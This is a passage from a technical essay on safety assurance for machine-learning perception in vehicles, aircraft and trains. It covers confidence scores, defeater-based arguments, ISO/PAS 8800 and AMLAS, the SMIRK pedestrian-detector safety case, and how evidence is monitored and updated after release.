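In their traffic-sign example, Herd and Burton first discount the classifier's recall by its calibration error, on the grounds that poor calibration may cause wrong classifications. But the recall already counts every construction sign the classifier got wrong, and they calculate the calibration error from the same 480 images, so the discount partly counts the same errors twice. The discount lowers the bound from 95.6% to 94%.

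Herd and Burton then discount the bound by how many combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, the data cover. The bound falls to 91% if the data cover 99% of the combinations, and to 70% if they cover 90%. If the missing combinations made up a tenth of real encounters and the classifier failed in all of them, recall would still be about 85%. Recall could be lower if the missing combinations were common, but the calculation doesn't account for how common they are. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still have to test how well the paper's distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

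Some doubts can't be measured by counting. For a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones, Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then raise it by hand because they know too little about the quality of the dataset. Raising it is more honest than leaving it at 0.0008, but a second analyst could reasonably add a different amount.

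### The case against confidence scores

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two researchers at NASA, examined numerical confidence methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give working safety engineers trustworthy results. Proponents usually presented an example in which their method gave a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway also constructed examples in which many of the methods gave unexpected results, and held that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes a method.

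*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes further problems that arise even when the arithmetic is sound. People tend to read a confidence of 0.96 as a failure rate of 4 in 100, and Diemert admits to making this mistake when first learning about such methods. A score with six decimal places looks more credible than "0.8", although both rest on expert judgement. If an improvement to the safety case raises the score from 0.87 to 0.89, nobody can say whether the difference means anything. Someone also has to choose the score at which the system may go on sale, so using a score doesn't remove the original problem of setting a threshold.

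There is also a difficulty with large arguments. If a claim needs n statements to be true, and the reviewer believes each with probability p_i, then

$$P(\text{all true}) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i),$$

however the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues applied this "sum of doubts" to a small part of a safety case about whether an AI model could help people carry out cyberattacks. It had seven components, and to reach 95% overall they needed 99.3% in each. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, gave the same requirement. AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, calls for 34 items of evidence. If the claim needed all of them, each would have to reach 99.85%. Few people can tell by judgement whether they are 99% or 99.85% sure of something.

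Barrett and colleagues point out that the result applies to arguments in which every part must hold. Several different lines of argument for the same claim could raise the total, but only if they don't share a weakness.

Some defenders of numerical methods have responded by building methods meant to avoid the unexpected results. This answers the counterexamples but not the lack of evidence from practice. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed one of these methods, recommend putting the probability inside the claim where possible, as in "the failure probability is below 10⁻³ per year". Statistics can then serve as evidence for the claim, and the reviewer only has to accept or reject the argument. This suits the aircraft braking aid, whose miss rate testers can measure over whole approaches. It helps less with a statement such as "the test signs resemble those at other airports".

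Diemert responds with *Certus*, a language in which reviewers express belief in words such as "high" or "very high". *Certus* represents each expression as a fuzzy set, which has gradual boundaries. Reviewers also write the rules for combining beliefs, such as a rule that only claim Y matters once confidence in claim X is high enough. This approach reduces false precision and makes the reasoning visible.

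Diemert evaluated the method through several analyses and a case study, which tested, for example, whether the result changes predictably when the inputs change and whether belief is lost as it is passed up the argument. Diemert argues that nobody can show that such a method gives correct results, because experts legitimately differ and there is no true answer to compare with. This is right for the confidence in a single safety case, but a comparison is possible over many cases. Someone could record the confidence in 200 claims and later count how many turned out to be false. Graydon and Holloway asked for historical studies along these lines, but none of the replies above supplies one.

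### Arguing against one's own case

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write one free of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook objections. Adding numbers doesn't prevent this bias if the same people supply them.

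The alternative is to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types, and weaknesses in the safety cases for SMIRK and the driverless train provide examples of each.

| Type | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | SMIRK's detector misses 16% of pedestrians at the edge of the frame |
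| Undermining | The evidence | All of SMIRK's test images come from a simulator |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The train's track detector may pass each of six conditions separately but fail when two occur together |

A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think that the claim is false. The other two show only that the case has not established the claim, which may still be true. The remedy depends on the type of defeater. More images from the same simulator would not resolve the second defeater, and a better detector would not resolve the third unless someone also tested the combinations.

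In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) build a method around the search for defeaters, which are ways a safety case can be wrong. They argue that engineers should look for defeaters as systematically as they look for hazards, the ways a system can cause harm. For each piece of evidence, they ask how strongly it supports the claim and how strongly it would support the opposite claim.

Suppose the braking aid passes 15,000 encounters without a miss. An aid that misses one sign in 50,000 would do this 74% of the time, while an aid at the permitted limit of one in 5,000 would do it only 5% of the time. The result is about 15 times as likely with the better aid, so it is strong evidence for the lower miss rate. A record showing that an inspector looked at the labels is about equally likely whether the labels are good or bad, so it is almost no evidence that they are good.

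Assurance 2.0 also applies Rushby's idea that the steps between claims should be deductive. A developer may, for example, break a claim into parts or replace it with one that is easier to measure, but must justify each step with a side claim.

The standard for acceptance is indefeasibility, which Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) describe in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* as confidence that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change the conclusion. This is stricter than requiring a high score. A safety case with 33 well-supported items and one unsupported premise might have an average confidence of 97%, but it is not indefeasible if the claim depends on that premise.

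Nobody can prove that no doubt has been overlooked, so a reviewer has to judge whether the search was thorough enough to make an oversight unlikely. A written record helps with this, and Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, records counter-arguments in its safety case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form for recording each doubt, with fields for why someone raised it, the assumptions behind it and how serious it could be. Recording the reasons for a doubt matters most when the developer dismisses it, because a later reviewer can then check whether the dismissal was justified.

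### True, false or uncertain

Hafver and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure without numbers. Each claim is true, false or uncertain. A claim takes the value of its supporting argument if the justification for using that argument is true. If the justification is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain, whatever the argument's value.

One example is software that finds cracks in photographs of a structure. The developer wants to claim that it performs as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person, but the evidence shows only that it performs as well as experts who look at the same photographs. Experts may find more cracks in person than in photographs, and until someone establishes whether they do, the top claim remains uncertain, however good the test results are.

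Before counting a basic claim as true, the reviewer applies four criteria:

- The evidence points in one direction, is large and representative enough, and includes an active search for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is clear, and someone has looked for hidden assumptions.
- Its source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified it.
- The method is an established one, or independent experts have examined it.

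The supplier's statement in the recall example fails at least the third test, so the claims about representativeness and recall are both uncertain. The verdict is the same as in Subjective Logic, but no one can change it by stating a figure of 99.95%.

A developer can still treat an unproved claim as an assumption if they can reliably enforce it, or detect when it becomes false and respond. A rule that stops the train in fog, for example, might justify assuming that it never runs in fog. No comparable control exists for the assumption that the test data represent everything the network will encounter.

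The procedure's drawback is that it ignores the size of a doubt, so a trivial uncertainty blocks the top claim as completely as a serious one. Hafver and colleagues accept this and hold that nobody should accept an argument with remaining uncertainties. They have not yet tested the method on real cases. If reviewers applied it strictly to a perception network, they might never be able to approve a release unless they relaxed their standard for calling a claim "true".

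They also mention a version with probabilities, and warn against it because it suggests too much precision:

$$P(C) = P(A)\,P(B) + 0.5\,\bigl(1 - P(B)\bigr).$$

If P(B) is the belief t, this equals the expected value that trust discounting gives with a base rate of one half. The two approaches therefore share the same structure, but they differ over whether to assign a number to a partly justified step or have the developer do more work on it.

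### Adding defeaters to the calculation

Some researchers want to keep the numbers and include objections. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, represent a defeater as a separate opinion that changes the opinion it attacks. Herd and Heinemann use one of the resulting operators, the "refuting challenger", which moves belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

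The adjusted opinion in the recall example has a belief of 0.980, a disbelief of 0.005 and an uncertainty of 0.015. If a reviewer has a belief of 0.1 in a defeater and the operator moves a tenth of the 0.980 to disbelief, the new values are 0.882, 0.103 and 0.015. This fits a rebutting defeater, such as a field report of missed pedestrians. Doubt about the supplier's unsupported figure should increase the uncertainty instead, because a lack of support is not evidence of failure.

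The type of defeater therefore determines how it should enter the calculation, and treating it as the wrong type can mislead as much as a wrong number. The software in *Certus* (2025) automatically checks for part of this problem by testing, before it calculates, whether the reviewer's rules comply with 12 general rules for handling defeaters. In one of Diemert's examples, the reviewer strongly opposes a claim if belief in its supporting claim is less than high and belief in a defeater is more than low. Otherwise, belief in the claim is high.

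Such a calculation can show which unresolved defeater weakens the safety case most, but not whether 0.1 was the right belief in that defeater or whether anyone has found the most important defeater.

### Whether reviewers find the flaws

Every method so far depends on people noticing what is wrong. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept the concern that human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Barrett and colleagues recommend that some of the people looking for defeaters come from outside the company. Outsiders have one less motive to overlook problems, but they know less about the system.

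Agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. If two reviewers each accept 90% of claims at random, they will agree on about 82% of them. They may also agree because they overlook the same problems, just as two networks trained on the same images can make the same errors.

Planting errors provides a more direct test. Suppose an organiser hides 20 errors, such as a test report for the wrong version of the network, in a safety case, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found three-quarters of them, and about 10 remain. Planted errors are often easier to find, because the organiser has to think of them first, so more than 10 genuine errors probably remain.

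Language models could make such reviews much cheaper. The 2024 study examined whether GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long surpassed, could propose defeaters. A model can list many plausible objections in minutes, but a reviewer needs to know how many planted flaws it catches and how many of its objections waste an engineer's time.

Barrett and colleagues use language models for a different task, estimating how likely a claim is to be true. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues replace the experts with language models. This makes the procedure repeatable, which addresses the complaint that two panels would give different numbers, and could make it more transparent than a human panel. But a panel of models can return the same wrong estimate every time, and copies of one model are not independent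 experts. Testing the panel on questions whose answers are already known would show how accurate its estimates are.

### When the search may stop

A search for defeaters has no natural end, since every answer can raise a new objection. One early proposal was to measure progress by the share of known defeaters that the developer has eliminated. If the developer has eliminated three of five, confidence is 3/5. Herd and Burton stress that 3/5 does not mean 60%, because it only describes the state of the argument. The figure is also easy to manipulate, since a developer who adds five trivial objections and answers them all moves from 3/5 to 8/10 without learning anything. *Defeater Cards* warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

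Barrett and colleagues instead suggest that the developer decide which defeaters to address first by considering how much each would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be justified and how much effort it would take to resolve. In the recall example, representativeness would come first on almost any weighting of these factors, and another round of ordinary testing would come last.

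They think a confidence score could help to show when further work is unnecessary for systems that can do little harm, but they expect that the most critical systems will always need maximum effort. This gives little guidance to the developer of a pedestrian detector, which is a critical system but has to be built on a limited budget. Diemert notes that real safety cases often contain doubts left unresolved because money, time or knowledge was limited.

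Two teams that search separately can at least estimate what they have missed. If the first finds 24 serious defeaters, the second finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists, the second team has found two-thirds of the first team's defeaters. If it finds the same share of all defeaters, the total is about

$$\frac{24 \times 20}{16} = 30.$$

Together the teams have found 28 defeaters, so about two remain. If only eight had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, with 24 still to find. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all defeaters are equally easy to find. Both assumptions usually fail in ways that make the estimate too low, because both teams find the obvious problems and may miss the same subtle ones.

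A large estimate is thus a good reason to continue, but a small one only weakly justifies stopping. Stopping is better justified if the developer has resolved every defeater that could overturn the top claim and a new team with different expertise finds no serious problems. The person who approves the system still has to accept each remaining doubt explicitly, which is easier to defend than accepting a score of 0.95.

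## What standards and published safety cases accept as enough

Willers and colleagues hoped in 2020 that standardisation would settle both the practices and the thresholds for addressing safety concerns. Standards have since settled many of the practices. Developers of road vehicles now have a standard for dangers that arise without a malfunction, a specification for AI, and detailed methods for building a safety argument. They still have to choose what recall or miss rate is safe enough and defend that choice.

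### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Borg and colleagues, who followed a draft of the standard when developing SMIRK, describe the process as a loop.

1. Analysts specify what the system should do, identify the risks, and record those that are acceptable as they stand.
2. For the others, they look for triggering conditions and judge whether the system responds acceptably to each.
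3. Verification tests check the system against its requirements in the known hazardous scenarios.
4. Validation searches for unknown hazardous scenarios. Any that it finds are then treated as known.
5. The developer estimates how likely the vehicle is to meet an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour. If the remaining risk is sufficiently small, the developer accepts it. Otherwise the developer changes the function and repeats the process.

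A developer needs a number to decide what "sufficiently small" means in the last step. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, explain that developers choose one of the standard's principles of acceptable risk, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver, and derive numerical validation targets from it for each class of scenario.

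In their own example, a feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but the perception software mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the feature there. Under ISO 26262, the older standard for malfunctions, they gave this hazard the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same hazard requires an assessment of the residual risk, because it could cause severe injuries and drivers can't always control it.

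Abbaspour and colleagues then propose that the software must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the car is on a suitable road, and make at most one false judgement in ten hours. But the software calculates its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each calculation counts as a judgement, the 99% requirement would allow 1,800 false judgements in that time. They also mention a target of 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. At 100 km/h, one false judgement in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the software meets this target only if at most one false judgement in a thousand leads to such an event. They present the requirements as a proof of concept and would tighten them if tests showed too much risk.

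### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of an argument

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), states that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" needed to make the residual risk from AI acceptably low, because applications of AI and their safety requirements vary widely and the technology is changing rapidly. The document therefore focuses on principles for a safety argument that each project has to build for itself.

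ISO still expects developers to use numbers. The specification has sections on the role of quantitative targets, on designing thresholds and on evaluating the finished argument, and an annex on typical performance metrics. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, lists many of its requirements. Four of them bear directly on whether a developer has done enough:

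- The developer must justify the detailed requirements for the AI system, by showing that they will achieve the safety requirements assigned to it or deal with its insufficiencies.
- The developer must report any requirement that the system does not fully meet, or meets for only some of its inputs.
- Every test case for a component must have pass/fail criteria.
- An argument must support the effectiveness of the chosen combination of measures.

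The last requirement goes further than the 2020 list of mitigations, because a developer must now consider how five separate measures work together before treating them as adequate. The third requirement makes the developer set a threshold but does not specify its value. Other requirements use words such as "sufficient", "adequately" and "reasonable". Two developers could therefore set very different limits on missed pedestrians and both conform, if each could justify its own limit.

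UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists what the case must address, but sets no pass/fail level of performance.

### Where AMLAS relies on judgement

AMLAS, the University of York's method, gives more detailed instructions for building the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Each stage has a template for part of the argument, and developers often have to return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

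| Stage | What the developer does | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Assigns safety requirements to the component and describes its surroundings | Whether the description is complete |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable limits on performance and robustness | Whether a network within those limits would be safe |
| 3. Data | Gathers separate data for development, internal testing and final verification | Whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
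| 4. Learning | Trains candidate networks, records the decisions and selects one | Which balance of misses and false detections is best |
| 5. Verification | Arranges independent tests on new data, and formal proofs where feasible | Whether the test data are varied and difficult enough |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the network on the vehicle's hardware and plans how to monitor it | Whether differences from the development setup matter |

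The template for the data stage includes a report explaining why the data requirements are sufficient. The developer writes this report, and the method suggests supporting it with expert review and statistical analysis. A developer can therefore complete the whole template with weak reasons, but the template shows a reviewer where to look for them.

Readers can also mistake the fifth stage's results for a failure rate. Paterson and colleagues want the final test data to contain more difficult cases than ordinary driving does. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the share of objects missed in such a test is not an estimate of the share missed on the road.

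They list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the desired properties of the data on safety grounds. These questions overlap with the difficulties Willers and colleagues described five years earlier.

### Where SMIRK's thresholds came from

The SMIRK safety case shows how developers fill in these spaces. Its performance requirements include four limits on errors. The table gives the results on the final test images, first for the detector alone and then with the "safety cage", which rejects unfamiliar inputs.

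| Requirement | Origin of the limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 metres | Worked example in AMLAS, then checked by experiment | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 metres | Inspired by an earlier study of such monitors | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres | The same study | 0.21% | 0.015% |
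| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 metres | Adapted from a system for pedestrian crossings | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network also had to place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres. It had to process ten images a second. A higher rate was not required because a faster reaction would hardly shorten the stopping distance. The rule that the system acts when a collision is less than four seconds away also has a clear physical reason, and the team checked it against braking distances.

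The team gives no such derivation for its limits on errors. Its hazard analysis supports a stricter limit for false detections than for misses, because drivers can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. However, the analysis does not explain why the limit should be 70 times stricter.

The "accuracy" in the first row depends on the share of test images that contain a pedestrian, because Borg and colleagues divide the number of correct detections by the number of all images. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3% on this test, and it would have failed if the test set had included enough images without pedestrians.

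The detector alone did not meet the limit on false detections. The team had set its confidence cut-off to produce 0.1% false detections per image on development data, but the same cut-off produced 0.42% on the internal test images and 0.21% on the final ones. The safety cage solved this problem. It compresses and then reconstructs the part of the image around a detected object, and rejects the object as unfamiliar if the reconstruction differs too much from the original.

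### What the safety cage cost

The safety cage rejected every cube and pyramid in the final test, but it also rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians that the detector had found. All the pedestrians were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of the images showed the same construction worker. The training images contained only three adults in casual or business clothes, which may be why he appeared unfamiliar.

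The final test used three people in the same scripted scenarios, so each should appear near the car about equally often. If so, the complete system misses the construction worker in more than 8% of images where he is within 50 metres, which would break the 7% limit if that limit applied to him separately. Borg and colleagues did separately check children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found a miss rate of 0.8%.

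These misses may matter more than their percentage, because SMIRK never reconsiders an object that the safety cage has rejected. One wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. The system did brake for the construction worker in all four simulated encounters that included him, and in all four repeats with small random changes. But a system that failed to brake for him in one of every twelve encounters would still pass all eight tests about half the time.

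The fourth requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. The detector alone meets both limits, but the complete system, at 2.3%, meets only the 3% limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

The SMIRK team reports other limitations. The simulated scenes barely vary apart from moving clouds, and contain only objects the team put there. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The safety cage was unreliable at close range, so it does not operate within ten metres of the car. The team states that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

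The team assessed the safety case through workshops and submitted it for academic peer review. The published case shows what the researchers and their industrial partners found convincing, but not what an approval authority would accept. The partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply legal liability, which may help explain why companies publish so few complete cases. Because SMIRK is open, outsiders can also find the results for the construction worker.

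### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

The BSI document applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects traffic signs, using stop signs as its main example. Hawkins, who also helped to develop AMLAS, starts from what the vehicle needs. The developer decides how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, considers how many it will encounter, and uses these figures to work out the proportion of images in which the network must detect each sign. In this example, the network must detect stop signs in 95% of images taken within 80 metres.

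This is a better procedure than borrowing a limit from another project. However, the document gives no values for the earlier steps, so a reader cannot check whether 95% follows from them. Two further requirements are that false detections occur in less than 1% of images and that the sign's position is correct to within 1.2 metres. At ten images a second, the limit on false detections would allow one every ten seconds on average, so later software has to filter them out.

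Hawkins combines all three into a single requirement that mean average precision be at least 0.90, and acknowledges that developers still have to justify this threshold. For one class of sign, with perfect placement of the boxes, it is easy to show that the threshold is not enough. Precision can't exceed one, so

$$AP = \int_0^{R_{max}} P(R)\,dR \le R_{max},$$

where R_max is the highest recall the network can reach at any confidence cut-off. An average precision of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that recall can reach 90%. A network that detects the sign in 90% of images with no false detections, and never detects it in the others, meets the requirement. It also misses twice as many images as the original safety requirement allows.

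The justification Hawkins proposes would not close this gap. Hawkins asks developers to show that any box placed badly enough to violate the precision requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. That would show that the precision requirement is not too strict. To show that it is strict enough, developers must show that any network meeting it also meets the 1.2-metre limit.

The data requirements are hard to meet in practice. The network has to handle four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. These make 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 cases across the 43 types of sign, although some combinations may be impossible. The dataset has about 52,000 images, too few to cover every case even if each image showed a different one. The example uses synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain, so the safety case must also include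 an argument that those images are realistic.

For fog, Hawkins wants to show that the detector is at least as good as a competent human driver. The test gradually adds haze to the images, and the network meets the 0.90 requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. This result is useful, but it does not compare the network with drivers. The developer also has to show that real fog in the operational design domain stays below that level, or keep the vehicle out of thicker fog.

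### How aviation and rail differ

Aviation guidance provides more of the top-level numerical limits. It sets the permitted probability of a failure according to its severity, such as the 10⁻³ per flight hour that applied to the aircraft braking aid, but the developer still has to derive the limit for the network. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning that calls for "learning assurance". Applicants must show that a network meets its requirements at a specified level of performance and will work well enough on new data, but no single level applies to every system.

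Existing software standards contain some measurable criteria, but these can become meaningless when applied to a network. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) discusses the requirement to measure how much of the program code the tests have run. In conventional software, code that the tests never run may reveal a function that nobody intended. A neural network runs almost the same code for every image, so a single random image can achieve high coverage. Nearly all of the network's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned, which code coverage does not measure.

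European and American standards bodies have been preparing a joint standard for AI in aviation, ED-324. They planned to publish it in 2024 but had not done so by January 2025, according to Thomas and Conrad. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) proposes using that automotive specification in the meantime. It would give aerospace developers a structure for a safety argument, but no numerical limits.

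Railways have less guidance on machine learning than either. Thomas and Conrad report that the European standard for railway software, EN 50716, mentions AI without explaining when developers may use it or how to certify it. European rules allow three ways of setting a safety target: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No code of practice exists for safety-critical machine learning. Driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks.

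When a perception system is compared with a human train driver, the target depends heavily on how the driver's performance is estimated. Simply assuming that drivers make one error in a thousand hours sets a demanding target. But one study found that drivers can prevent only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they have little chance to see the obstacle and react in time. By that estimate, a system that prevented half of such collisions would be better than a driver.

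The German project safe.trAIn, which produced the track detector and the six conditions discussed earlier, concluded from explicit risk estimation that a 1% probability of failure on demand is appropriate. This means the system may fail in one out of every hundred situations in which it has to act. Supporting this claim with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent, representative encounters without a failure, compared with 15,000 for the aircraft braking aid.

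The 1% limit applies to the whole function, so it does not determine how often the network may miss a person in one image. The project's safety argument relies on development processes suited to perception, unconventional forms of redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. Thomas and Conrad expect that a machine learning component alone will reach only a low level of safety integrity, and that the surrounding system will have to compensate, for instance by checking the component's output against maps or conventional software.

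### The rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN body responsible for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a parallel regulation for approving vehicles, number 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The technical regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

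The rules make the safety case central to approval but do not appear to set a general threshold for perception. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the January draft as avoiding a single performance metric. According to the report of a UN meeting in March, published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring. The final texts may still contain some numerical limits, but a minimum recall for all perception networks would conflict with this approach.

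The rules apply to systems that perform the entire driving task, so they do not cover an emergency brake that assists a human driver, like SMIRK. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules as a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

### Should standards set the numbers?

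Fixed thresholds would make products easier to compare. The American tests with reflective clothing were informative because every car approached the same dummy at the same speed. If each manufacturer had chosen its own dummy and passing score, all three cars might have passed. Fixed thresholds would also give small developers a clear target and spare reviewers from evaluating a new derivation for every product.

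They would also leave less room for self-serving choices. Developers who set their own limits usually know roughly what their network can achieve, and may choose a limit it already meets. SMIRK's change from 1% to 3% may have been an oversight, but a reviewer cannot easily rule out that it was decided after seeing the results, a doubt that would not arise if someone else had published the limit.

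The case against a fixed limit is that the same score can mean different levels of safety in different systems. If a faster aircraft had six images of each sign instead of the braking aid's 12, and still had to detect the sign in half of them, it would miss 25 times as many signs at the same recall of 0.9, even if the errors were independent. A single threshold would therefore be either unsafe for the faster aircraft or unnecessarily strict for the slower one.

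A network that recognises 95% of pedestrians on a quiet rural road may recognise far fewer in a city, so a standard would have to specify the test images as well as the score. Developers would then train for those images, and the score would gradually become less informative. ISO's point about the pace of change also applies, because a required score based on what networks can do today may soon be too easy to reach.

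These objections are convincing for a network's recall, but much weaker for the performance of a complete function. The probability that a train fails to react to a person on the track means the same thing whatever sensors or software the train uses. An authority can set a limit for that probability, as aviation authorities do for failures of a given severity, and leave developers to derive the limit for the network. The authority's limit would still have to vary with the operating environment, but not with the detector's design.

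Standards could also govern how developers choose and report thresholds without setting the values. They could require developers to record each threshold and its origin before the final test, apply it separately to each group of pedestrians, and explain any later change. For SMIRK, this would have exposed both the change from 1% to 3% and the system's failure to recognise the construction worker in more than 8% of nearby images.

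## Reviewing the decision after release

A reviewer approves one version of a network for stated conditions, based on the evidence available at the time. Cars that use the network may stay on the road for ten years or more. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to keep monitoring the system in the field, to check their estimate of the residual risk and to find new risks.

### How evidence goes out of date

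A test score predicts later performance only if the network keeps receiving the same mix of images as in the test. Abrecht and colleagues describe several reasons the mix will change. Seasons change within months, fashion and technology change within years, and cameras deteriorate with age. Use in new regions brings unfamiliar objects and weather.

Such changes may barely affect an average. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and 10% of people on electric scooters, and scooter riders grow from none to 2% of the people a car meets. The overall miss rate rises only from 1% to 1.18%, but riders now account for 17% of the misses. Similarly, new cars can hide the effect of ageing cameras in an average over all cars, but comparing cars by age would reveal it.

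### What survives retraining

Developers usually respond to such changes by retraining the network on new images, which produces a different network with its own weaknesses. Some evidence in the safety case never depended on the network, so it remains valid.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and limit on acceptable risk | Still valid if the vehicle's task and conditions are the same |
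| Threshold for single images | Still valid where it rests on speed, braking and frame rate; any assumption about how misses coincide needs a new check |
| Checks of the test labels | Still valid for those labels |
| Test images | Reusable, unless developers trained on them or used them to choose the new version |
| Recall, overall and in each condition | Measure again |
| Confidence cut-off, calibration and monitor settings | Set and test again |
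| Robustness proofs | Prove again |
| Share of misses that radar catches | Measure again |
| Kilometres driven without a failure | Apply only to the old version, but developers can replay the recordings |

A reviewer who compares only total scores can overlook new failures. Suppose the old version missed 100 of 10,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 80 of them. If only 20 pedestrians are missed by both, retraining removed 80 misses and introduced 60 new ones. The reviewer should ask to see the new misses, which engineers call regressions, because all 60 of those pedestrians might be wheelchair users.

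The old version's record can still support a claim about the new one. Let r be the share of encounters in which the new version misses an object that the old version finds. The miss rates then satisfy

$$p_{new} \le p_{old} + r.$$

Suppose the old version of the aircraft braking aid passed 30,000 encounters without missing a sign, which supports a miss rate of at most one in 10,000. The developers then replay another 30,000 representative approaches through both versions and find no regressions, which supports a regression rate r of at most one in 10,000. Together, these results support a miss rate of at most one in 5,000 for the new version, the maximum allowed for the aid. Each result has 95% confidence, so the combined result has at least 90% confidence.

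A direct test of the new version would take only 15,000 approaches at 95% confidence, but someone would have to determine whether the camera passed a sign on each one. Comparing the versions requires this check only on approaches where they disagree. But the comparison can't be repeated indefinitely, because each retraining adds another r to the limit.

### Bringing field evidence back into the argument

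Evidence from the road reaches the safety case in five steps.

1. The developer attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim. UL 4600 calls this a safety performance indicator, and a value beyond the threshold counts as evidence that the claim is false. Herd and Heinemann distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes or interventions by the driver, from leading ones, such as the rate of detection errors, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt.
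2. The network runs in shadow mode. It processes live images, but a human driver or an approved older version controls the car, so its errors can't cause a crash. CUBICS, the method that keeps a separate estimate for each driving situation, can use such data.
3. The car records disagreements. It might save the last ten seconds whenever the driver brakes hard and the network has detected nothing ahead, or when radar and camera conflict. It should also save some moments at random.
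4. Someone establishes what was really there, using the full recording and any other sensor data.
5. The developer updates the claim for the conditions in which the evidence arose, and decides whether to collect more data, retrain the network, restrict its use or withdraw it.

The recorded disagreements are a list of suspected errors, and a developer can't calculate a miss rate from them without knowing how many pedestrians the car passed in total. Shadow mode also tests the network only in situations that arise when someone else is driving. A careful driver who slows early in fog may never encounter the situation where the network would fail.

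For the last step, Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists over a set number of observations, so that developers don't keep reversing their decisions. They also suggest recording each decision for auditors.

### Updating confidence while the car drives

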